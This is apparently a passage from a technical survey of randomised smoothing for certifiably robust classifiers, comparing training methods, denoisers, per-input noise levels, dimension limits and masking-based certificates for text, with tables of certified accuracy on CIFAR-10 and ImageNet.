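- Partway through training, the program discards every image whose estimated vote share is too low. At σ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.4, and 80% of the training images remain.
- It then shows images with longer estimated radii to the network more often.
- It rotates each noise vector, keeping its length, until the network mislabels the copy or the search runs out of steps. This provides the rare harmful noise that random draws miss on easy images.

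At σ = 0.5, the method reached an ACR of 0.760, compared with 0.757 for CAT-RS. Its average over three runs was 0.759, so the lead is too small to mean much. At σ = 1.0 it was clearly ahead, with 0.844 against 0.815, although training had discarded 42% of the images. On ImageNet, the same approach without the second change came close to the best earlier results but did not beat them. A method that ignores the hardest training images can therefore match years of progress in ACR, which is strong evidence that the metric does not reward robustness on those images.

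However, results for the separate changes suggest that accuracy falls mainly because of training on worst-case noise, rather than because hard images are discarded. With only the first two changes, which drop a fifth of the training images and favour the easiest ones, the network at σ = 0.5 certified 68.5% of the test images at radius 0, 60.1% at 0.25 and 51.0% at 0.5. Plain noise training with four copies certified 68.7%, 57.6% and 45.7%, so the two changes raised accuracy at the larger radii and barely lowered it at radius 0. The researchers' own table of separate changes uses the one-copy baseline at this noise level, which makes the first two changes look even better. When they added the search for harmful noise, accuracy at radius 0 fell to 59.3%. SmoothAdv and CAT-RS also train on worst-case noise, each in its own way.

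### Which gains survive at fixed radii

Because ACR can hide such losses, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the vote shares of all test images, which readers can use to calculate certified accuracy for any radius and any number of noisy copies. One training method is then clearly better than another only if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has more images with vote shares above that threshold. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS is better than SmoothMix by this standard. None of the five objectives is better than plain noise training, because they all have fewer images above thresholds near 0.5.

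In Sun and colleagues' comparison at σ = 0.5, all five objectives certify a larger share of images than plain noise training from radius 0.5 onwards, by about 4 to 5 percentage points at radius 0.5 and 10 to 15 at radius 1.0. At radius 0 they certify a smaller share, by 3.4 to 8.1 points, with SmoothAdv losing least and SmoothMix most. At radius 0.25, SmoothAdv, MACER and the consistency penalty are level with plain noise training, CAT-RS is slightly behind, and SmoothMix is 2.4 points behind.

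Fixing σ still makes the comparison somewhat artificial, since someone who cares about short radii would choose less noise. Sun and colleagues also suggest comparing methods at each radius using each one's best noise level. The table does this for CIFAR-10, using their measurements at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The SmoothAdv results come from its developers, who took the best of all their models at each radius, including those with σ = 0.12.

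| Training | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise, four copies | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| SmoothAdv, best of all models | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| MACER | 68.3% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| Consistency | 67.4% | 57.5% | 35.9% | 22.9% | 16.6% |
| SmoothMix | 67.6% | 56.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 18.6% |
| CAT-RS | 68.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |
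| Sun and colleagues' three changes | 69.1% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% |

Every method now beats plain noise training at every radius shown, and at radius 2.0 each certifies about three times as many images. These gains are real, even though ACR is misleading about which images benefit. Sun and colleagues also accept that the field has made progress at large radii.

Progress since SmoothAdv is less clear. Between radii 0.5 and 2.0, its best models from 2019 are within about two points of CAT-RS, and at 1.5 they are slightly ahead. The SmoothAdv figures benefit from a search over hundreds of models, and the value at 0.25 is partly due to the lower noise level.

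The newer methods mainly make these results easier to obtain. A single CAT-RS model at σ = 0.5 certifies about as many images at radius 1.0 as the SmoothAdv model with the highest ACR at that noise level, and its accuracy at radius 0 is nine points higher. Consistency regularisation comes within a few points of both. It takes about twice as long to train as plain noise training and has one main setting to adjust, so it is a reasonable first choice when computation is limited.

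## The cost in clean accuracy and how it can be reduced

Every training objective requires choosing a noise level σ. More noise makes larger radii certifiable but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Cohen and colleagues measured both effects for plain noise training, with the same σ in training and voting and 100,000 noisy copies per image. Their 2019 results are a common baseline for later work. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a 110-layer residual network, with clean accuracy in the radius 0 column.

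| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network can reach about 95%, so even the lowest noise level costs some 12 percentage points.

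No single σ is best at every radius. At σ = 0.12 the classifier has the highest clean accuracy but certifies nothing at radius 0.5, which lies beyond the sampling limit of 3.8σ. The certified accuracy curves for σ = 0.25 and 0.50 cross just before radius 0.5, and those for 0.50 and 1.00 meet at radius 1.0. Moving from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1.00 raises certified accuracy by 22 points at radius 1.0 but lowers it by 30 at radius 0.

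On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a 50-layer residual network and 500 test images:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The summary table lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.50, but σ = 0.50 cannot certify any radius beyond 1.9 with this many copies. At radius 1.5, σ = 0.50 is still ahead of σ = 1.00. With a million copies it could certify radii up to about 2.2, so σ = 1.00 is needed at radius 2.0 partly because of the number of copies used.

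### Results from 2025

Two 2025 papers, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues) and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev), report much better figures. Both put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of the classifier. Sun, Mao and Vechev tested a large pretrained vision transformer behind such a denoiser. The table compares its results with those from 2019 at the same noise levels.

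| Data and σ | Clean, 2019 | Clean, 2025 | Radius 0.5, 2019 | Radius 0.5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 77% | 86.6% | 42% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 66% | 73.5% | 43% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 47% | 48.0% | 34% | 32.2% |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 57% | 74.4% | 46% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 44% | 56.0% | 38% | 47.8% |

At larger radii, Hedayatnia and colleagues report the better results of the two papers. They certify 46.6% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, and on ImageNet they certify 64% at radius 1.0, 40% at 2.0 and 29% at 3.0. They tested only 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, so sampling error can shift these figures by about 4 and 10 points respectively. Other work from 2025 or 2026 may have done better.

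Even with the newer networks, raising the noise level σ from 0.50 to 1.00 on ImageNet still lowers clean accuracy by 18 points.

### Detail that the noise erases

Some of the loss is due to the images themselves. With enough noise, no classifier can reliably tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog. Small images reach this point with less noise. Cohen and colleagues show a photograph of a hummingbird at 56 by 56 and at 224 by 224 pixels, both with noise of σ = 0.5, and the bird is easy to recognise only in the larger version. Larger images tolerate more noise because averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise and keeps all the detail that an image half as wide would show.

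The same arithmetic applies to a whole ImageNet picture. Shrinking it from 224 pixels across to 32, the width of a CIFAR-10 image, averages each block of 49 pixels into one, which reduces noise of σ = 1.00 to 0.14. Broad shapes therefore remain visible at the highest noise level in the table. Fine detail is harder to make out, and many of ImageNet's thousand classes, such as similar breeds of dog, differ mainly in fine detail.

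### Limits of the network and its data

Other losses occur because the network fails to learn what the noisy images still show. One sign of this is that Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network did much worse on noisy test images than on noisy training images.

The two papers from 2025 allow a more direct comparison, because both used the same denoiser design on CIFAR-10 with different classifiers. Neither classifier was trained on noisy or denoised images. At σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 78.4% with a 110-layer residual network and 86.6% with the transformer. At the next noise level, the figures were 62.0% and 73.5%. The noise erased the same detail in both cases, so the difference of 8 to 12 points must come mainly from the classifier. The comparison doesn't show how much of that difference is due to the transformer's larger size and how much to its earlier training.

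More training data would probably help less at high noise levels. Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on unperturbed training and test images from four collections, for classifiers that used noise training and voting. As σ rose, both accuracies fell and the gap between them narrowed. A classifier that misclassifies its own training images has either too little capacity or too little detail in its inputs.

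### Losses in the vote

Voting can lower accuracy even if the base classifier is perfect, because the smoothed classifier can mislabel every input in a compact region, like the disc in the earlier example.

Counting a finite number of votes also lowers accuracy slightly. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure labelled 65% of the images correctly with 100 noisy copies, 68% with 1,000 and 69% with 10,000. Most of the difference comes from abstentions, which count as errors. Their certification procedure gives 67% at radius 0 even with 100,000 copies, probably because it requires the winning label to have more than half the votes, whereas prediction only requires a clear lead. Published clean accuracies for smoothed classifiers usually come from certification, so they may slightly understate how often the vote is right.

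### A noise level below which no training label is lost

Gao and colleagues asked how much noise a classifier can train with before it has to mislabel some of its own training inputs. They model the trained classifier as a weighted vote among the training inputs. At a point z, each training input x′ supports its own label with weight n_σ(z − x′), where n_σ is the density of the noise. A training input x is sure to keep its label, whatever labels the others have, if its own weight exceeds all the other weights together:

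n_σ(0) > Σ n_σ(x − x′), summed over all other training inputs x′

For Gaussian noise this becomes

Σ exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)) < 1

The threshold is the value of σ at which the condition first fails for some training input. Below it, the classifier can reproduce any assignment of labels to the training set. Above it, the classifier cannot reproduce at least one assignment, which gives the crowded input one label and all the other inputs another.

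In one example, nine points lie in a plane, with noise spread evenly over a disc around each point. Only one point has the label −1. When the discs have a radius of 1/8, no point affects another and every point keeps its label. At a radius of 2, the noise from three of the other points reaches the −1 point, so the opposite label outweighs −1 there by three to one.

The threshold depends on the most crowded training input. If all 49,999 other images were at a distance of 10 from a CIFAR-10 training image, the threshold for that image would be σ = 2.15. If two of them were at a distance of 1.0 instead, it would fall to 0.85.

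The theorem concerns only the labels of training inputs, so it does not guarantee that test accuracy stays the same below the threshold. Accuracy also need not fall above the threshold, because the assignment that becomes impossible gives an input a different label from everything around it, and neighbouring photographs often belong to the same class.

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST digits with random labels, so neighbouring images usually had different labels. Without noise, the network learned all the random labels in each of 30 trials. Its accuracy on the training images fell steadily as the training noise increased, and voting lowered it further. Noise therefore limits which labels a network can learn, but random labels are a much harder case than real ones.

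This limit can also be an advantage. In a standard result of learning theory, a learner that chooses among |H| possible labellings, one of which is correct, needs at most about

ln(|H|/δ)/η

examples to get an error of at most η with probability 1 − δ. If noise rules out many wrong labellings but leaves the right one, fewer examples are enough. Gao and colleagues cite Zantedeschi and colleagues' observation that added noise sometimes raises accuracy, and say that their threshold explains it. The explanation is incomplete, since below the threshold noise excludes no labelling, so this argument predicts no gain there. An improvement would require noise above the threshold that happens to spare the correct labels. In Gao and colleagues' own measurements with voting, clean accuracy fell consistently as noise increased. Reports of gains seem to involve mild noise in training or noise inside the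 network, as in Popovic and colleagues' tests.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

If two inputs with different labels are less than 2r apart, a classifier cannot have a robust radius above r at both. If all such pairs are more than 2r apart, a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust at radius r. In the earlier example with two points on a line, one threshold achieves both, but the noise objective can still cause training to mislabel one of the points when the classes are unequal. People can usually recognise a photograph after a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.0, which suggests that most photographs do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness at this radius.

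Randomised smoothing has a stricter limit. To certify radius 1.0, the right label needs 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.50 or 84.1% at σ = 1.00. If the noise makes more than the remaining 2.3% or 15.9% of the copies unrecognisable, better training cannot produce the certificate. Nobody seems to have measured how close current classifiers are to this limit on photographs, since the limit depends on the best possible classifier for noisy images.

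Progress since 2019 shows that much of the original loss in clean accuracy came from how the classifiers were trained. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 17 points at the same noise level, σ = 0.50. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00, it rose by only one point. That could mean accuracy is near its limit there, but the evidence is weak because the transformer was not trained on denoised images.

### Denoising before classification

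Noise training asks one network to cope with the noise and recognise the object. In 2020 Salman and colleagues proposed dividing the work. In their method, denoised smoothing, a denoiser D first cleans the noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier f then labels the result. The smoothed classifier returns

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(D(x + δ)) = c) is largest

The certificate remains valid because the theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier. D and f together count as a base classifier, and the noise is still added to the input before either is applied.

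A denoiser helps because it lets an ordinary classifier apply what it learned from clean photographs. The denoiser cannot restore detail that the noise has erased, since its output depends only on the noisy image.

Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser for this purpose. One possible loss is the squared difference between the denoised and the clean image. Another, the stability loss, compares the classifier's predictions for the two images, and Hedayatnia and colleagues report that it works better. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues avoided this training by using a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise from them in many small steps. The procedure for each vote is as follows:

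1. Add Gaussian noise of level σ to the image x.
2. Find the step t of the diffusion model at which its own ratio of noise to image is closest to σ. The model describes the image at this step as √ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, so the ratio is √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ). Multiply the noisy image by √ᾱ to match.
3. Let the model predict the noise in a single pass, and subtract the prediction ε̂.
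4. Pass the result to the classifier and record its label.

Removing the noise over all t steps would take much longer, and the errors of the steps would add up. With a single pass, the denoised image is

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

so any error in the predicted noise remains in the image, multiplied by σ.

The single pass approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and this average may not look like a real image. For example, if the only clean inputs are −1 and 1, equally common, and the noisy input is 0, the average is 0, which is not a clean input. The classifier then receives inputs unlike those it trained on, a problem known as covariate shift. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the distance between 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and their denoised versions grew with σ, both in ℓ2 length and in a measure of perceived similarity.

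### Training the classifier on denoised images

Carlini and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier, continuing its training on denoised images with their true labels. Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that random noise seldom produces the most misleading denoised images, so they search for noise that does. They draw a noise vector ε, add it to the image, denoise the result and compute the classifier's loss. They then change every coordinate of ε by 0.1 (0.05 for ImageNet) in the direction that raises the loss. By default, they do this once before denoising the image with the new noise and training the classifier on the result.

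On CIFAR-10 the step changes the noise vector by 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, while the vector's typical length is 55. Standard Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of only 1 in any single direction, so a random draw would almost never move that far in the harmful direction. The classifier therefore learns to handle errors that would hardly ever appear in the vote.

The table shows their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network as the classifier. Each entry uses the best noise level for its radius.

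| Training of the classifier | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuned with random noise | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned with harmful noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

The models that did best at radius 1.0 had clean accuracies of 62.0%, 72.8% and 75.2%. Cohen and colleagues, using a residual network of the same depth without a denoiser, needed σ = 0.50 to certify 22% at this radius, with a clean accuracy of 66%. Denoising and fine-tuning together raise both certified and clean accuracy. The difference between the two kinds of fine-tuning is less certain, because the gain of 3.8 points at radius 1.0 is within the sampling error for 500 images, unless both methods were tested on the same images.

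Training on harmful noise lowered clean accuracy in some methods designed to raise the average certified radius (ACR). Hedayatnia and colleagues found no such loss in comparable models. On ImageNet, the model that did best at radii up to 1.5 had a clean accuracy of 79%, compared with 76% after fine-tuning on random noise.

Denoising does not always improve accuracy. On MNIST, the methods with a diffusion model had clean accuracies between 93.8% and 96.0%, while SmoothMix and consistency regularisation, which use no denoiser, reached about 99%. The methods without a denoiser were also ahead at radius 0.5, and the denoiser had a clear advantage only at radius 1.25. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, SmoothAdv, also without a denoiser, had the best result at 74.9%. Denoising also adds computation, because every noisy copy has to pass through the denoiser, which on ImageNet has 552 million parameters,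 compared with 87 million for the classifier.

### Choosing the noise for each input

Images differ in how much noise they tolerate. When Sun and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 test images at many noise levels σ, the σ that gave the largest certified radius varied widely between images. A classifier could therefore use little noise on images that tolerate little and more on the others. If it always picked the best σ for each image, its certified accuracy at every radius would be at least as high as with the best fixed σ.

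The basic proof does not allow the noise level to vary between inputs, because it assumes that an image and its perturbed version get the same amount of noise. Suppose inputs lie on a line and the base classifier returns label A between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere. At the point 0, with σ = 0.5, label A gets 95.4% of the votes, which would certify a radius of 0.84. But if the rule for choosing the noise switches to σ = 2 at the point 0.1, only 38% of the noisy copies there get label A, so the vote goes to B even though 0.1 is well inside the supposed radius.

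Earlier methods avoided such switches, but each had a drawback. Some assigned a noise level to a ball around each test input as it arrived and stored these balls, so a result could depend on which inputs had come before. Súkeník and colleagues proved a guarantee for noise that varies across the input space, but it allows only very limited variation. Jeong and Shin's Multiscale method tries fixed noise levels and selects the largest that yields a certificate, although a smaller one may certify a larger radius.

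### How Dual Randomized Smoothing restores the guarantee

Sun and colleagues prove that the noise need only stay constant near the image. If the chosen σ is the same everywhere within a distance R_σ of x, and the standard certificate at that σ gives a radius R_c, then the label cannot change within

min(R_σ, R_c)

Every perturbed image within this distance gets the same noise as x, so the standard proof applies without change, regardless of how the rule assigns noise farther away.

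To establish R_σ, they treat the choice of noise as a classification problem. A second network, the variance estimator, picks one value from a short list, for example 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. Randomised smoothing of this network, with its own fixed noise of σ = 1.0, then gives a radius within which its choice cannot change. The full procedure has three steps:

1. Vote over noisy copies of the image with the variance estimator to choose σ, and compute R_σ.
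2. Vote over new noisy copies at the chosen σ with the classifier to get the label, and compute R_c.
3. Return the label with the smaller of the two radii.

Either certificate could be wrong by chance, so the failure probabilities add up. Allowing each a 0.05% chance of failure keeps the total at the usual 0.1%. At σ = 1.0, with an estimated lower bound on the vote share of about 0.99, this reduces the radius only from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

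To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues first compute an approximate radius for each training image at each noise level, using 100 noisy copies. They turn the radii R_i into target probabilities exp(R_i)/Σ exp(R_j), which penalizes a wrong choice more when it reduces the radius more. With three noise levels, radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 give the middle level a target of 0.71, while radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give it only 0.36. A consistency penalty makes the estimator's choice more stable under noise. They then fine-tune the classifier at the noise levels the estimator selects.

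### Results with per-input noise

All the CIFAR-10 results below use 10,000 noisy copies, which lowers the largest certifiable radius to 3.2σ. The classifiers with a fixed σ were not fine-tuned.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.50 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
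| Fixed σ = 1.00 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Dual, no fine-tuning | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

Sun and colleagues stress the comparison with Multiscale, reporting relative improvements of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, or about 6 percentage points each. At radius 0, their method is 6 points behind Multiscale.

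The dual method compares less favourably with a fixed σ than their description of strong performance at all radii suggests. Even after fine-tuning, its certified accuracy is lower than that of the plain σ = 0.50 classifier at radii 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25. It can, however, certify radii beyond 1.6, where σ = 0.50 certifies nothing, and it does slightly better there than σ = 1.00. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned method is less accurate than the best fixed σ at every radius listed. Its clean accuracy is 74.0%, compared with 74.4% for σ = 0.50, and its certified accuracy at radius 2.0 is 17.0%, compared with 24.0% for σ = 1.00.

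A perfect variance estimator would match or beat every fixed level, so the shortfall must come from the estimator. It sometimes picks a poor noise level, and sometimes R_σ is shorter than R_c and limits the final radius. Both problems are hard to avoid because the estimator works from copies of each image with noise of σ = 1.0, the level at which CIFAR-10 classifiers lose the most accuracy. Less noise would make the choice easier but would lower the maximum of R_σ. Similarly, the consistency penalty lengthens R_σ but makes the choice of σ less accurate.

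The method takes about 60% longer than standard smoothing to certify an image, 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1 on one GPU. Preparing the estimator's training data took six hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and about 5,400 GPU-hours for ImageNet, although tests suggest a fifth of the ImageNet training images would be nearly enough.

The theorem also permits a different classifier at each noise level. The variance estimator then routes each image to a network specialised for its σ. In a CIFAR-10 test with one network for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0, replacing both with stronger ones improved the combined system. Using a new network for one noise level requires retraining only the estimator, so this version could benefit from better denoisers and classifiers as they appear.

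## Other norms, high dimension, text and control policies

Gaussian noise certifies a ball in the ℓ2 norm because it spreads equally in all directions. But an attacker may face a different limit, such as a cap on the total change to an image or on the change to any single pixel. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, worked out which noise suits each limit.

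### The shape of the noise

Suppose the noise adds an independent random amount between −λ and λ to each stored number, with all amounts equally likely. The noisy copies then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ around the image. If an attacker adds a perturbation v, the cube moves with the image. The share of it that ends up outside the old cube is

1 − Πᵢ(1 − |vᵢ|/(2λ)) ≤ ‖v‖₁/(2λ)

where Π multiplies over all coordinates and ‖v‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute changes. Label A can lose at most this share of the votes, so it keeps its majority within an ℓ1 distance of

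R = 2λ(p_A − ½)

With λ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.4, or 102 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Within this radius, an attacker could change one input value by 102 steps or 102 values by one step each.

The best shape for the noise depends on the norm, as a two-dimensional example shows. If the noise is spread evenly over a shape of area 1 and the image moves a short distance, the share of noisy copies that leaves the old shape is that distance times the shape's width, measured perpendicular to the movement. The table gives the largest loss an attacker can cause per unit of distance.

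| Shape of the noise | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Disc | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Square standing on a corner | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Yang and colleagues prove the general rule that the best noise shape is the norm's Wulff crystal, a term from physics for the shape that minimises a crystal's surface energy. It is a cube for ℓ1, a ball for ℓ2 and a complicated polytope for ℓ∞, which a ball approximates well in high dimension. The theorem compares distributions whose level sets have equal volumes, and it applies to images on which the vote is nearly even. When the majority is large, the advantage can reverse. At the same standard deviation, uniform noise certifies a larger ℓ1 radius than Gaussian noise only if p_A is below about 0.93.

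In experiments, uniform noise clearly beat Laplace noise, the previous standard for ℓ1. The table shows certified accuracy with the best noise level for each radius. The networks were also trained with noise.

| Data and noise | ℓ1 radius 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 49% | 42% | 25% |

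For ℓ2, the other round distributions they tried did about as well as the Gaussian but no better.

The shape of the noise distribution matters less for training when the noise is small. Bishop's expansion uses only the mean and variance of independent noise, so uniform and Gaussian noise of equal variance add the same gradient penalty to the loss.

### Small changes to every pixel

A perturbation that changes each of d numbers by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of r therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 protects it against changes of

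0.5/√150528 ≈ 0.0013

to every number, about a third of one of 255 grey levels. An image stored in whole grey levels cannot even change by so little.

On ImageNet, a certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 12.2 to cover the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 29% of their ImageNet test images at radius 3.0, which covers ℓ∞ changes of just under two grey levels. On CIFAR-10, the radius needed for 8/255 is only 1.74. The best SmoothAdv models certify 29% of the images at radius 1.5 and 18% at 2.0, so their certified accuracy at 8/255 is between 18% and 29%.

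### Why other noise does not solve the problem

A base classifier could label an image by its total brightness, the sum of all its pixel values. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 typically changes this sum by σ√d, or 97 for an ImageNet image. An attacker who raises every value by one grey level adds 590, more than six times as much, and can overturn almost any vote. A real network is unlikely to work this way, but a certificate based only on vote shares must also hold for classifiers that do.

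Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, turn this example into a proof. They assume that the noise is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, symmetric around zero and continuous, and that the winning label has at least half of the votes. With two labels, the certifiable ℓ∞ radius is then at most

σ/√(2d(1 − p_A))

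For p_A = 0.99 this limit is 7.1σ/√d, while Gaussian noise certifies 2.3σ/√d, so no other noise of this kind can do more than about three times as well as Gaussian noise at that vote share. Uniform noise, the best choice for ℓ1, does far worse for ℓ∞. Its limit is 2λ/d, which is less than 0.002 of a grey level on ImageNet at σ = 0.25.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They require only that the noise protect every base classifier whenever the winning label leads by more than δ. For an ℓ∞ radius of ε, the noise variance in at least 99% of the coordinates must then grow in proportion to d. They conclude that the noise will obscure the content of large enough images, and that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is already almost optimal.

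These results differ in how much they rule out at actual image sizes. Suppose that we want to certify 8/255 on ImageNet when the vote is 75% to 25%. Gaussian noise achieves this at σ = 18. The bound by Kumar and colleagues requires at least 8.6 from any independent noise. The explicit bound by Blum and colleagues, whose average variance is

ε²d(1 − δ)/(800δ²)

requires only 0.61, a level at which ImageNet classifiers still work reasonably well. Their theorem is therefore informative about how the noise must grow, but it does not exclude a useful certificate at this size. For independent noise, the stronger bound comes close to doing so.

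Yang and colleagues prove a third result, which allows the noise distribution to differ from image to image. If the noise leaves distant inputs distinguishable, the certifiable ℓ∞ radius is still at most of order 1/√d. Choosing the noise level for each input, as in Dual Randomized Smoothing, cannot exceed this limit. It might be possible to exceed it by collecting more information about the base classifier than its vote shares. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues that collects such information, but it is 100 times slower.

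### Larger images tolerate more noise

Cohen and colleagues had anticipated the objection that a fixed ℓ2 radius means less in a larger image. One can adapt a smoothed classifier for 56-by-56 images to 112-by-112 images by first averaging each two-by-two block of pixels into one. Averaging halves the noise, so one can double the noise level in the larger images without changing the votes, which doubles the certified radius.

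This answers the objection for ℓ2, but the ℓ∞ radius only stays constant, because doubling the image's width and height doubles √d as well as the ℓ2 radius. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 at 56 by 56 pixels becomes 2.0 at 224 by 224, and both protect against changes of about 1.3 grey levels per pixel.

The construction also weakens the conclusion that Blum and colleagues draw. It raises the variance of the noise in proportion to d, as their theorem requires, but the noise does not obscure the image because there are more pixels to average. Higher resolution therefore does not in itself make ℓ∞ certificates impossible. They are difficult because a radius of 8/255 requires so much noise at any resolution. An ImageNet image with noise of σ = 18, shrunk to the width of a CIFAR-10 image, would still have noise of about σ = 2.6, far above the levels at which classifiers do well.

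Some later papers state the limits too broadly. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) says earlier results suggest that smoothing is doomed in high dimension, but the 2020 results do not rule out a constant ℓ2 radius. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024, not the similarly titled 2025 paper) concludes that the ℓ2 radius shrinks as d grows, citing an upper bound with a factor of 5/√d. But the bound's other factor, the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise, grows like σ√d for Gaussian noise at a fixed σ, so the bound stays near 5σ.

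Norms also describe many real changes poorly. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a generator on pairs of original and altered images, for example the same scene under different lighting. The generator turns an image and a short list of numbers z into an altered image, and the permitted changes are those with ‖z‖ ≤ ε. They use these sets in both adversarial training and randomised smoothing. The guarantee from smoothing covers only changes the generator can produce, so its value depends on how well the generator imitates real ones.

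### Noise for text

A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and there is no natural way to change a token slightly. Gaussian noise can be added to the tokens' embeddings, and the ordinary theorem then gives an ℓ2 radius in embedding space. This covers replacing a word only if the two words' embeddings are closer together than the radius, and it does not cover inserting words, which changes the length of the sequence. The noise can also mask, delete or replace whole tokens, in which case the certified radius is measured in the number of changed tokens.

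Masking gives the simplest proof. For a text of L words, of which an attacker may replace up to r, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose k of the L positions at random, keep the words there and mask all the others.
2. Let the base classifier label the masked text.
3. Repeat this many times, take the most frequent label A, and compute a lower bound p_low on its share, as for images.
4. Calculate the probability that at least one of the r replaced words is among those kept:

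Δ = 1 − C(L − r, k)/C(L, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

5. Certify r replacements if p_low − Δ is above one half.

If none of the replaced words is among those kept, the masked copies of the original and the altered text are identical and get the same label. The attack can therefore change A's share by at most Δ. For a text of 100 words and a p_low of 0.95, this gives:

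| Words kept | Δ for one replacement | Replacements certified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 11 |
| 10 | 10% | 5 |
| 20 | 20% | 2 |
| 30 | 30% | 1 |
| 50 | 50% | 0 |

The same reasoning works for images if the attacker can change only a few pixels. Yang and colleagues cite certificates for this setting by Levine and Feizi and by Lee and colleagues.

As with images, the proof holds however the base classifier was trained, but getting useful results depends on the training. To certify five replacements, the classifier has to recognise the topic or tone of a text from one word in ten, and training only on complete texts includes no examples of this. Language models that learn by filling in masked words have been trained on incomplete texts, though usually with far fewer gaps. Training on texts masked at the same rate as in the vote is the counterpart of noise-augmented training, and it involves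 the same trade-off, since heavier masking certifies more replacements but hides more of the meaning.

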